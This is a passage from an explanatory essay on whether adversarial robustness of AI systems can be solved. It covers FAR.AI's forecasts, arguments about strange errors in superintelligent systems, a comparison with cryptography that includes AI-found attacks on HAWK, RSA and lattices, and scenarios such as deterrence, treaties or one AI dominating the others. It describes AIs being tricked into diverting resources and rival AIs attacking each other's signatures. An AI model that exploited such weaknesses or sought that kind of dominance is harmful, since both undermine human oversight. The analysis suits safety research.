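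By the same reasoning, FAR.AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* counts adversarial robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. It would still count as solved if attackers could permanently trick an AI into giving them 10% more in a trade. They could even divert most of its resources for a while, as long as this did no permanent harm and they eventually ran out of such tricks. A defender could therefore meet the definition even if it always remained vulnerable to some adversarial examples.

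### When might someone solve the problem?

In 2023, FAR.AI researchers gave subjective odds relative to the arrival of transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

| When robustness is solved | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
| After transformative AI | 45% |
| Never | 35% |

The 20% estimate reflects the chance of a sudden insight, or of steady progress if today's systems are vulnerable simply because they aren't capable enough. The researchers thought this unlikely if transformative AI was less than a decade away. Once it exists, much of the world economy would depend on vulnerable systems, so people would spend far more on the problem, and AI could do much of the research. The argument that the problem will never be solved is that better machine learning helps attackers as well as defenders,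 so the balance may stay about the same. People also have general intelligence and still fall for manipulation, as when cult members give up their possessions or their lives.

Evidence since then does not clearly favour either side. New models resist old attacks much better, but adaptive attackers still beat them. Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that tests of defences for language models had become less rigorous than tests of image classifiers were a decade earlier, so reports of progress deserve some suspicion. Dziemian and colleagues concluded in 2026 that training models to resist attacks is not enough on its own, and recommended designs that isolate untrusted input.

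Other writers reason from what they expect a superintelligence to be like. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the entry *Won't we be able to exploit the AI's critical weakness?* answers "No." It calls the expectation of a critical flaw, such as an inability to understand love, "Hollywood logic", arguing that stories need such a flaw and real AI has nothing like it. This is a good reason not to count on a convenient weakness, but it doesn't address adversarial examples, for which there is experimental evidence.

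In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) expect even the most capable AI systems to sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks. They build on philosopher Susan Schneider's description of "savant" systems, which are far above people in some ways and far below them in others. They reject the idea that intelligence falls on a single scale. In their view, intelligence is the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of surroundings, and a system built very differently from a brain will have different gaps in its abilities. They compare these gaps to optical illusions, which fool people without showing that they lack intelligence.

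People experience optical illusions without anyone using them to take control, so an enemy can't necessarily exploit a strange error. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that an AI better than people at nearly everything is likely, so their argument applies less directly to a defender with that ability. Both views could be right about human attackers. But a superintelligence might still make strange errors that no person could find and that another AI with a similar design and enough computing power could.

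### The comparison with cryptography

FAR.AI draws its hope for a solution after transformative AI from the history of secret codes. For centuries, people broke most of the codes that others invented, and in the Second World War both sides read many of each other's messages. DES, a cipher introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were too short. Its successor AES, adopted in 2001, has withstood intense study. Defenders eventually found methods that, though hard to invent, are impractical to break as far as anyone knows.

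HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics after about 60 hours of work. According to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026), the discovery reduced the work needed to recover a secret key for the smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme.

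In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found cheaper attacks on old 1,024-bit keys for RSA, a widely used encryption system. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

At the end of that month, Anthropic published an attack on structured lattices, the mathematical objects behind the main US standards for resisting quantum computers. The attack exploits the extra algebraic regularity that makes encryption with these lattices faster. It needs a large quantum computer and has an advantage only at enormous lattice sizes. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the standards use sizes of 256 to 1,024, which are far too small for the attack to help. A panel of cryptographers estimated in CIRG's *Initial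 Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions. Anthropic's research also found no better attack on unstructured lattices and strengthened the theory behind them. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, remains confident in its standards but wants cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections given AI's rapid progress.

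Less is known about other discoveries that AI companies have reported privately. US agencies said on 2 December that these affect some systems in use but pose no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, says they are separate from the lattice papers and remain unpublished. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, passes on an unconfirmed report that they include a break of P-256, a common elliptic-curve system. He adds that cryptographers call a system broken when it is weaker than expected, even if nobody can yet use the attack to read a message.

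Defenders have mostly kept their lead in cryptography, though years of failed human attacks are now weaker evidence that a system is safe. Schneier points out that the newest systems have been studied least, which may leave them more vulnerable to attacks by AI. CIRG recommends combining systems based on different mathematics and making each one easy to replace.

Defenders have less of an advantage with neural networks than with ciphers. In a well-designed cipher, each extra bit in the key doubles the work of an attacker who tries every key and adds almost none for the defender. When attackers improve, the defender can often respond with a longer key, as with RSA. Nobody has found anything similar for a network that judges messages, and in the experiments by Howe and colleagues, extra training added more work for the defender than for the attacker. Nasr and colleagues draw the same distinction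 between attacks that are far beyond any current technology and attacks that take a few days on a cluster of graphics chips.

Advances in codebreaking could also harm an AI defender directly. Its machines use secret keys and signatures to authenticate one another's messages, and many of its verified protections assume that nobody can forge those signatures. A rival that failed to fool the network might attack the signatures instead.

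### If nobody ever solves it

FAR.AI's researchers describe mutual deterrence, in which nobody launches a serious attack because the victim could retaliate, as one of several ways powerful but exploitable AI systems might coexist. They consider it unstable because it is often hard to tell who carried out a computer attack, and many groups can attempt one. Transfer makes the attacker even harder to identify, since a rival that prepares its attack on its own machines leaves the victim only one message to investigate.

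The systems could also agree not to attack one another, as countries do in arms control treaties. They might modify themselves so that they provably couldn't attack any other signatory, though it would be hard to check that each had done so. The rule would also be hard to write, because nobody can define a hostile message precisely.

A third possibility is that one AI gets far enough ahead to defend itself against all the others. Concentrating power this way would have its own dangers, but FAR.AI's researchers think it might be better than constant conflict. Governments or companies that foresaw the conflict might build a single system together to balance their interests. As a precedent, the researchers cite the Baruch Plan of 1946, a failed proposal to give the United Nations a permanent monopoly over nuclear technology.
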